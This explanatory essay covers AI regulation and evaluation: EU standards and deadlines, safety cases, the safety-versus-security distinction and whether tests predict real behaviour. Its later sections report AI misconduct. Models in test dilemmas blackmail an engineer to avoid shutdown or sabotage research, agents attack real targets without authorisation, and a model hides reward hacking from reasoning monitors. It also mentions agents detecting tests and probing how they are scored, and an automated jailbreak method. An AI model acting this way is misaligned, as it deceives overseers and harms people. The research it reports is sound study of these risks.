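Legislators also postponed the deadlines. The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the duties for listed uses were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in products on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that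 the delay is partly meant to let companies have standards and guidelines before they must comply.

Even the finished standard on risk management may not give a number for acceptable risk. According to the summary in *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". So legislators left the meaning of "acceptable" to the committee, and the committee's draft leaves it to the provider. The bank's supplier would have to write down its criterion, and an inspector could check whether the system meets it, but the supplier would still choose how many wrongly refused mortgages are acceptable.

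### Trustworthy, or acceptably risky

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023), Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object that the Act treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU's idea of trust is too simple, and that it promises more than such a law can deliver.

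A welfare office's software might wrongly stop one payment in 1,000. An assessor may find that acceptable, especially if human officials made more mistakes. A claimant might still distrust the office for good reasons that the error rate doesn't measure. Perhaps the office has ignored appeals in the past or bought the software mainly to cut spending. The claimant also can't take the application to a competing office, the way a customer can switch shops.

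Equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk also hides whose judgement counts. The official definition of trustworthiness refers to stakeholders' expectations, which would include the claimant's, but under Article 9 the provider can assess whether a risk is acceptable without asking claimants. Laux and colleagues warn that people may then trust systems more or less than is warranted, for instance by trusting a poor system because it has passed an assessment.

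Bareis similarly complains in *The trustification of AI* that the EU's rules never define trust, and that a declaration of conformity with EU standards serves as the main sign that a system is trustworthy. Some providers assess their own systems, so users have to trust the provider's own account of whether it deserves trust.

A defender of the Act might answer that legislators can limit risks but can't make an office deserve its claimants' trust. "Trustworthy" appears in the Act's statement of purpose, while Articles 9 and 15 impose their duties without using the word. This defence seems right about enforcement, since no provider will escape a duty because the EU has misunderstood trust. But the EU presents the Act as a way to promote trustworthy AI, and Laux and colleagues' objection to that promise still applies.

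### How a safety case works

Suppose the shop owner and the supplier take the lawyers' approach and agree in their contract that the refund agent must be "acceptably safe". They then need a way to find out whether it is. Industries such as aviation and defence often use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's offshore industry adopted the method after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. AI companies now write safety cases for their own models, though people disagree about who should judge those cases.

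*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) explains how engineers build an assurance argument. They start with the main claim and divide it into smaller claims, stating why the smaller ones together support the main one. They keep dividing until a test result or other evidence can support each claim directly. Many engineers draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument.

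The reasons in a safety case are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them. A *defeater* is anything that would overturn them. It may show that the claim is false, that the evidence is unsound, or that sound evidence does not support the claim. Engineers deliberately look for defeaters and either answer them or record them as open.

A short safety case for the refund agent could cover wrong deletions. In this example, the database deletes a record only after receiving a code it sent to the phone number on that record.

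| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At 2,000 messages a day, the shop will wrongly delete fewer than one record a year on average |
| Reason for that level | The human clerks wrongly deleted two records last year |
| Argument | A wrong deletion needs two independent failures: the agent attempts it, and the code check lets it through |
| Evidence about the agent | A clerk checked 3,000 messages and found no wrong attempt, so the rate is below one in 1,000 |
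| Evidence about the check | It blocked all 3,000 test deletions that lacked a valid code, so it fails less than once in 1,000 |

Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than 0.73 wrong deletions a year among the 730,000 messages the shop handles. Each rate comes from the rule of three and has 95% confidence, so we can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

A sceptic hired by the owner might then find three defeaters:

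- **The agent can edit phone numbers.** An impostor could have the number changed first and then receive the code. The supplier can answer this by removing the agent's permission to edit numbers.
- **Customers may approve deletions by mistake.** If the agent picks the wrong record, its owner may get a text message, assume that it concerns a refund, and enter the code. The check then works exactly as designed and the record is still gone.
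- **The supplier will update the model.** The supplier would then have to repeat the test of the agent, which takes a day and a half of messages.

The mistaken approvals weaken the case most, because the 3,000 blocked deletions don't show what customers do with a valid code. Until someone tests that, the owner can rely only on the evidence about the agent, which is consistent with up to two wrong deletions a day. The supplier could reword the text message to name the record and warn that the code will delete it, then test the message on real customers.

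The two parties now disagree about things they can investigate, which is much better than arguing over whether the agent is "safe". But the case doesn't prove that one lost record a year is acceptable, and a customer could reject the reason it gives, which is the clerks' record. It also covers only deletions, not refunds.

### Extending the method to ethics

Porter and colleagues propose to fill such gaps by arguing for a broader claim, that using a system is *ethically* acceptable. They consider it acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably object to its use in the intended setting. Four principles from medical ethics support this claim:

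- **beneficence:** the system benefits the people it affects
- **non-maleficence:** it does them no unjustified harm
- **respect for human autonomy:** they can still live and act for their own reasons
- **justice:** benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed among them

Transparency has a supporting role, since people can't object to something they don't know about. Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical robotaxi service in a city centre. They want the people affected to help complete and check each case.

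For the refund agent, the argument would have to address honest customers who are refused refunds. The shop saves on clerks while those customers lose money to the agent's errors, so a claim of justice fails unless they get something in return, such as a quick appeal to a person. This problem would not have shown up in the error rate or the safety case.

The method lets people see which principle a claim rests on and challenge the evidence for it. It does not make ethics measurable, since "reasonably object" is as open a term as "appropriate". Porter and colleagues don't want people to apply the method mechanically.

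### Value judgements in technical committees

A standards committee that decided how many creditworthy people a bank may wrongly refuse would be making a moral and political choice, although its members are mostly there for their technical knowledge. In a second paper, *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe two ways committees could handle such questions. They could answer the questions themselves, but their answers would lack democratic legitimacy. Or they could write down whatever people already agree on and leave the rest to developers or users.

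The draft on risk management seems to confirm that prediction, because it lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. The committee avoids a decision it has no mandate to make, but leaves it to companies that profit from a lenient answer.

Responsibility for the content of the standards is also unclear. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that it "is not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and check the final drafts against the law, but maintained that it may not interfere in their "technical content". This distinction works for the format of a log file, but not for a level of acceptable risk, which is both a technical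 figure and a value judgement.

Outsiders also struggle to find out who makes the choices. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it can see which national body appointed each expert on JTC 21, but not who employs them. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is only weak evidence against the charge that industry dominates the committee, because an independent consultant may have industry clients. The campaign group wants consultants to disclose their clients.

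The Commission replies that translating law into specifications requires industry's expertise, that anyone can comment on a draft during the public consultation, and that the European Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard. The Commission also funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. The trade unions' share averages 366,000 euros a year, which is little money for following the technical work on standards of every kind.

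The way European standards are made may change. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*). The Commission has also proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standards (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

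Laux and colleagues propose that standards require "ethical disclosure by default", meaning minimum tests, documentation and public reporting. For example, a bank's supplier would have to publish how often its system wrongly refuses people in different groups, and people with the legitimacy to decide would judge whether those rates are fair. The proposal fits the lawyers' approach because it leaves the term open while making public the facts needed to apply it. It depends on someone having the power to reject a system once the figures are published.

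### Planning around "appropriate"

Companies complain, more practically, that they must design a product years before a court explains what the law required of it. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research programme RAi UK, draws on earlier research projects and on an April 2025 workshop with researchers, policymakers and industry leaders. It finds broad agreement on principles such as fairness and robustness, but reports that people still have to link them to measurable factors case by case.

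General toolkits for detecting bias or explaining decisions often don't meet the certification requirements of high-stakes sectors. Many systems lack systematic specifications, so testers have little to test against. Audits are expensive, especially for small firms. The white paper also criticises the lawyers' approach directly, arguing that flexible rules must be clarified through litigation, which leaves critical decisions to judges who get little technical input. These findings come from experts' discussions and project reviews, and don't measure how common each problem is.

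Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that turns what people want into specifications, has not worked out how to specify trustworthiness. In *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025) write that the problem "remains underexplored". They propose combining two existing methods. One guides a team through 60 concerns that arise in machine-learning projects, such as explainability and bias. The other provides structured documents for recording the resulting requirements, so that people can trace each one to its source.

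Their example is software that screens job applications. The team asks personnel managers, data scientists, lawyers and regulators for their concerns and assigns each concern to a document. One resulting requirement is that a plain-language explanation must accompany every decision, which a tester can at least partly check. But another is only that the system must comply with the AI Act, and the entry on robustness mentions disturbed inputs without specifying a level of performance or the size of the disturbance. Villamizar and colleagues present this as a vision for future work, so the example is understandably thin. But the method as illustrated only helps a team remember to consider robustness, not decide how much is enough.

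EU legislators have conceded part of the companies' complaint. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, they acknowledge that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessments made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also narrowed one open term, "safety component", because its vagueness risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The term now covers AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and excludes AI that only adds convenience or efficiency. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

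Fixed numbers would make planning easier, but legislators would first have to agree on them, and agreement on AI ethics tends to weaken once it has consequences. In *Talking Past Each Other?*, Evers compared statements by the Commission, Google and Microsoft from 2017 to 2023. They largely agreed about "ethical" AI while the rules were voluntary, but their differences emerged when the Commission proposed binding law. The evidence is narrow because it covers only two companies and relies on one researcher's reading of the documents, but it suggests that open terms can make it easier to pass a law at all.

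A company can reduce its own uncertainty by writing a safety case early that sets and justifies a threshold, then asking a regulator or customer to challenge it. For a small firm, this is a greater burden relative to its size than looking up a number would be. Lawyers can reply that "appropriate" will become clearer as standards appear and courts decide cases, as "reasonable" did. But the first providers will have no precedents to use, and no court can find a high-risk system in breach of Article 15 before the duties begin in December 2027.

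## Which harms count as safety and which as security

The safety case for the refund agent covered only wrong deletions. The supplier picked that harm from a longer list, and a different harm would have required different tests. People who work on AI safety also have to choose which harms to address, and they choose differently. Someone worried about hiring software that rejects women won't measure the same thing as someone worried about an AI that escapes human control, however good their methods are.

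### Four answers to what "AI safety" covers

| What AI safety covers | What to check in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| All harms from AI | Lost records, leaked addresses, wrong refusals, and whether some groups get more of them |
| Catastrophic harms from future systems | Very little, except perhaps whether the underlying model could help build weapons or escape control |
| Hazards that safety engineers can analyse | Each way the shop's system can fail, with its likelihood and severity |
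| Visible malfunctions and attacks | Lost records and successful tricks, but not unfairness in decisions that look normal |

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), defends the widest definition of AI safety. Under its "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on reducing AI's contribution to bias, surveillance and job losses therefore counts, as does research on preventing AI-enabled terrorism and runaway AI.

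They suspect that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but work with a narrower one. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, described "The AI Safety Problem" in 2024 as a threat to humanity's survival or control over its future. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and count only research that uses its methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

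### The argument for the widest answer

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept would best explain what typical research in the field has in common and help to reduce harm. They don't claim to have discovered what the words really mean.

Typical research includes experiments on whether models withstand manipulated inputs, attempts to understand models' internal workings, and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. The methods differ widely, but all of this work aims to prevent harm. Limiting the field to future catastrophes would exclude much of it, since most experiments use existing models and apply to small harms as well as large ones. For example, the text a language model learned from can lead it to produce hate speech as well as instructions for a bomb. Limiting the field to engineering would exclude the philosophy, as well as proposals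 such as licences for training large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities that aim to reduce harm. The first ranks projects and chooses experts to consult solely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second uses the same criterion but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Both restrictions exclude some useful projects before anyone has judged their merits.

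They add two practical worries about the focus on catastrophe. Researchers who experiment on current models would have to claim that their results carry over to future ones, and those who already share the focus are the most likely to make that claim. Two similar experiments could then be treated differently because of how the researchers describe them. Companies could also talk about distant disasters while resisting rules for the products they sell now.

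One objection to broadening the field is that work on catastrophes would get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its *automatic* priority. It would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect it doesn't.

This argument is less informative than it looks, because the best project on a full list is always at least as good as the best project on part of it. A community that ranked projects perfectly would have no reason to restrict itself to part of the list, but real funders make mistakes. Suppose one project will certainly prevent ten deaths, while another has one chance in 10,000 of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people. The second prevents 100 deaths on average, but a committee that dismisses small chances will choose the first unless it has set money aside for preventing disasters. If the true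 chance is one in a million, however, the second project prevents only one death on average, and the reserved money does less good than it would if spent on the first. The case for a broad field therefore depends partly on whether funders tend to underestimate or overestimate small chances, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence on this.

The argument from unity works well against the narrower conceptions but doesn't establish where the field ends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out research on who may legitimately hold power over others through AI, on justice for people whom AI has harmed, and on transparency as something valuable in itself. They doubt that the research in a wider field could have anything in common. But "research on making AI morally acceptable" also has a single aim, and it would cover all three topics.

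Their definition also describes a field of research rather than a property of a system. It gives the shop owner a list of harms to ask about but no way to combine them into a score.

### Harm from a system that works

Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, argues in *AI Safety* (2024) that AI can be "safe", as governments and companies use the word, and still do serious harm. In the paper's example, an AI rejects a job applicant for reasons that track gender or race. The software has no bug in the usual sense, and nobody has attacked it. The applicant would normally have to prove discrimination, but can't do so if the system gives no reasons. As long as "AI safety" doesn't require transparency, the employer can still call the system safe.

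Deepak P. distinguishes three kinds of transparency: about code and training data, about the system's objectives, such as profit, and about the reasons for each decision. The US executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to share safety results with the government, which is none of the three. Deepak P. fears that the label will give a "veneer" of safety to racist policing software or to gig-work platforms that set poor wages.

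Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count the applicant's rejection as a safety problem, and transparency as safety work wherever it prevents such harm. They largely agree with Deepak P. about how people use the word "safety", but they want to broaden its meaning, while he thinks safety is an insufficient goal for anyone who cares about the good of society.

Structural harm is also easier to detect than the example suggests. An auditor could send the hiring system 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rejections. The auditor would need access to the system but not an explanation of its decisions. An individual applicant can't run this test, so Deepak P.'s point about the burden of proof still holds.

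### Accidents and adversaries

Computer scientists usually separate safety from security by whether anyone intends the harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. An attack involves an asset (such as the model or a customer database), an adversary who wants to exploit it, and a vulnerability that makes this possible.

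A message that Alice sends to Bob can illustrate the difference between safety and security. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. With a 32-bit checksum, a thoroughly garbled message will pass by chance about once in 4.3 billion times. But if Eve intercepts "refund 40 dollars" and changes it to "refund 400 dollars", she can calculate a new checksum, and Bob will accept the message every time. To prevent this, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the text and a secret key that only she and Bob know.

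Like the checksum, an average failure rate is a poor guide to what happens under attack. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of requests that take the form *x*, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the agent fails on such a request. The average failure rate is the sum of *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all *x*. Ordinary customers determine *p*(*x*) without knowing where the agent is weak. An attacker looks for the *x* with the highest *f*(*x*) and sends only that, so the relevant rate for security is the maximum of *f*(*x*).

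Suppose the refund agent fails only on one odd phrase, which appears in one ordinary request in a million. At 2,000 messages a day, ordinary customers will trigger the failure about once every 500 days. Someone who has found the phrase can use it 100 times in a morning and collect 4,000 dollars. The rule of three can't exclude such an attack, since even 300,000 ordinary messages without a failure may not include the phrase.

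### What security testers measure

Security testers start with a *threat model*, which specifies an attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and then estimate how much that attacker must spend to succeed. Suppose it takes a week of work, worth $5,000, to find a phrase that makes a shop's AI system grant false refunds of $40 each. The attacker profits only after 125 refunds, so the shop could make the attack unprofitable by having a clerk review the account after 100. But this works only if the attacker keeps the phrase secret and uses one account. If he sells it to fifty others, each buyer can profit from a handful of refunds.

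A system can also become easier to attack without changing at all. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards across many kinds of request. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that has held up against human testers for weeks may fail quickly once attackers have a tool like this.

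Other tests concern people who use AI to attack someone else. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, its cybersecurity experts test how much useful help they can get from models and how little human input an AI agent needs to complete a task. The institute also planned to measure *uplift*, or how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the internet alone. If 30 of 100 novices complete a hacking exercise with a model's help and 10 of 100 complete it with the internet alone, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The method is still unsettled, and NIST, a US agency, opened a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February.

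### Cases on both sides of the line

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that safety and security overlap. A hacker who takes over a self-driving car and crashes it has caused a safety failure by breaching security. A safety flaw can also weaken security, as when an agent that relies too readily on its inputs becomes easy to manipulate. Safety and security measures can also conflict, since publishing how a model works helps people find its faults but also helps attackers.

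A harder case arose in 2026, when AI agents in a routine hacking test by the AI Security Institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later investigated why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The incident was a security problem for the victims, but also a safety failure for the developer, because no human had told the agents to attack those targets. Lin and colleagues' definitions would class it as a safety failure, since they place misaligned objectives under safety.

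When choosing a test, however, whether anyone or anything is searching for weaknesses matters more than the attacker's intentions. An average failure rate is as misleading for an AI agent that tries one route after another until a defence fails as it is for a human hacker. The same is true for an honest customer who rewords a refused request until the agent complies. If security were defined by malice, the customer's case would count as safety, and testers might wrongly rely on a failure rate.

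### The institutes that changed their names

The UK and US governments have changed which of these words they use for the offices that test AI. The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and promised that it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) put both safety and security in scope, and said the institute would not designate any system "safe".

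On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of the department were handling. It would gain a team on criminal misuse and keep studying risks that come from the models themselves.

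Lin and colleagues recommend using "security" to mean protecting AI systems from attackers, whereas Kyle mostly used it to mean protecting the public from people who use AI.

Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted its focus had been on security "from the start". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle also maintained that the work "won't change", but that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was "deeply concerned". Readers can use the institute's own list of posts to compare what it planned in 2023 with what it published before and after the change.

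| Topic in the 2023 plan | Published before the renaming | Published after it |
|---|---|---|
| Help for attackers | Tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities (May 2024) | Many tests of hacking ability, and a method for testing help with fraud |
| Safeguards | Tests of how well they work (May 2024) | An automated attack on the best-defended systems (February 2026) |
| Loss of control | A plan for safety cases (August 2024) | Tests of whether models would sabotage safety research (April 2026) |
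| Human influence | A study of whether people want humanlike AI (September 2024) | Studies of persuasion (December 2025) and of models that flatter users (April 2026) |
| Bias and discrimination | No post | No post |

The list supports Hogarth more than the launch promise does. The institute was already concentrating on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in 2024, and after the renaming it continued to study harms that involve no attacker. It also set up a team on societal resilience, citing among its reasons chatbots that have influenced young people toward self-harm. But a list of posts doesn't include everything an organisation does, and it can't show whether the institute would eventually have studied bias under its old name. Kyle's letter did remove a task that the founding document had assigned.

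The American change went further, at least in its stated aims. The US AI Safety Institute had described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI" (quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini). On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the US Department of Commerce told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gave the centre tasks that have little to do with safety or security, such as opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring US dominance of international AI standards.

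Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. The published work partly supports both views. Before the change, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they were still working together, but on the hacking ability of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. They found that it was behind the leading American models.

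Later comparisons are harder. The centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the US government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some work has appeared in partnership or as guidance, including the draft on uplift and a test of chemistry risks described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), but it does not replace public reports on how particular models performed.

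### One Chinese word for both

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so English translators have to choose between them. In September 2024 China's national standards committee on cybersecurity published a document officially titled *AI Safety Governance Framework* in English. *Anquan* appears in both the document's Chinese title and the committee's Chinese name, but is translated as "safety" in the title and "security" in the name. The framework covers deliberate attacks on AI as well as accidental faults, which English readers might not expect from the title. When diplomats agree to cooperate on "AI safety", the Chinese text may also cover security, on which governments are usually much less willing to cooperate.

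### What evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for a broad field would be stronger if methods developed against everyday harms also worked against catastrophic ones. Researchers could check, for example, whether training that reduces hate speech also makes a model less likely to explain how to build a weapon. They could also check past grants to see whether funders tend to neglect unlikely disasters or overrate them. The usefulness of a failure rate also depends on a factual question, whether someone is searching for the system's weaknesses.

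No experiment could show that discrimination is or isn't a safety issue. Kyle left it to other teams because of a choice about how one institute should use its money and staff, and people can criticise that choice without claiming that Kyle misunderstood the word "safety". The shop owner can avoid the argument about the word by listing the harms in the contract, with a clause on fraud that specifies how much time, skill and money the hired tricksters get.

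## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

Even with every harm listed in the contract, the shop owner has to judge the refund agent by tests that the supplier ran before the launch. Engineers need those tests to predict what will happen to customers, because a measured failure rate has little use except as a forecast. Social scientists accept that a test can predict well, but they want evidence of this for each new test and each new use. Direct evidence is scarce because companies rarely publish how often their AI systems fail in use. Researchers have mostly compared tests with other tests, which can show that a score has lost its meaning but not that it predicts anything outside the laboratory.

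### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. They put the results on a common scale and combined them into one capability score, a weighted sum whose weights spread the models as far apart as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

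| Benchmark | Property its users want to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | How well people can supervise AI on work that is hard to check | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
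| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that would help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. By that standard, the top four benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that this is true of around half of safety benchmarks. A company could therefore train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

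An overall score on BBQ, the test of social bias, hides a difference between its two halves. In half of the questions the text leaves the answer open, and the model should say so rather than rely on a stereotype. Results on that half had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. In the other half the text supplies the answer, so the model mostly has to read carefully, and the correlation was 0.77. The BBQ paper included the second half only for comparison, but Google DeepMind has reported performance on it as a safety result. The difference between the halves may help explain why Desai and colleagues found BBQ closer to reasoning tests than to other tests of bias.

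The study also casts doubt on one ingredient of the Princeton reliability score. The Brier score, which Princeton uses for predictability, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

Here *c* is the confidence that a model reports, and *a* is the share of its answers at that confidence that are right. Only the first part measures calibration, meaning how closely *c* matches *a*. If one agent is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and each always reports exactly that confidence, both are perfectly calibrated and the first part is zero. The second part is 0.24 for the less accurate agent and about 0.05 for the other, so they score 0.76 and 0.95 on Princeton's scale. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration alone. A rise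 in Princeton's predictability score may therefore partly reflect higher accuracy rather than better calibration.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be a good forecast. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, TruthfulQA predicts something that users care about. But the correlation undermines the claim that a company's safety work caused the improvement. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, because random scores wouldn't correlate with capability. The 26 models are from 2024 or earlier, and many belong to the same few families, so they provide less evidence than 26 unrelated models would. The negative correlations probably remain the most useful warning, because they show that a model can become safer in one respect and more dangerous in another as it improves.

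### Training on the test

A score can also lose its meaning after someone trains a model to pass the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test is whether the model blackmails the engineer. Two others tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved 22% of the time on average, so the researchers tried several kinds of extra training.

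| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI resists the temptation | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much material of that kind | 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises *people* about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last kind of training used only a twenty-eighth as much text as the one above it. Both models scored about 1%, so a buyer could not have told them apart by that score alone. But in a broader set of automated audits that resembled neither kind of training, training on advice reduced misbehaviour, whereas training on similar dilemmas did not.

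Anthropic also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

The three dilemmas were a small sample of the situations in which a model might be tempted. Results on a sample support conclusions about the rest only if the sample has not been singled out, and training on near copies of the dilemmas singles them out. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Kutasov and colleagues also call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

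When the training in the experiment did not resemble the test, a better score did go with better audit results. A score is therefore better evidence if the supplier can show what the training contained. However, the audits are also tests, which Anthropic designed and AI models largely carried out, and they cover a limited set of failures. The experiment shows that one test can stop predicting another, but not how often either model would misbehave in use.

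### Penalising the evidence

In Anthropic's experiment, the model did at least behave better in the dilemmas. A training run at Google shows how an indicator can improve while the behaviour gets worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might tamper with the tests that check it.

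Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

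Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the signs in its solutions reflect the true number, it took 126 at the end, 46 of them silently. Anyone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, although the model was cheating about a quarter more and hiding it four times as often. (The number of shortcuts it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The vocabulary shrank much more than that, presumably because the model described many of them in fewer or blander words.)

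In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The run was small and contributed to no released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Google cites this result as a reason it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The reasoning is useful as evidence only while the model gains nothing by changing it.

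### Products that recognise a test

A product can also pass a test because it detects that it is being tested. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary drives.

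Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model may come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because many tests look artificial. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, it will misbehave in 0.2% of them. In the shop, where it rarely has reason to suspect a test, the rate will be close to 2%, about ten times the rate in testing. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to learn how OpenAI scored them.

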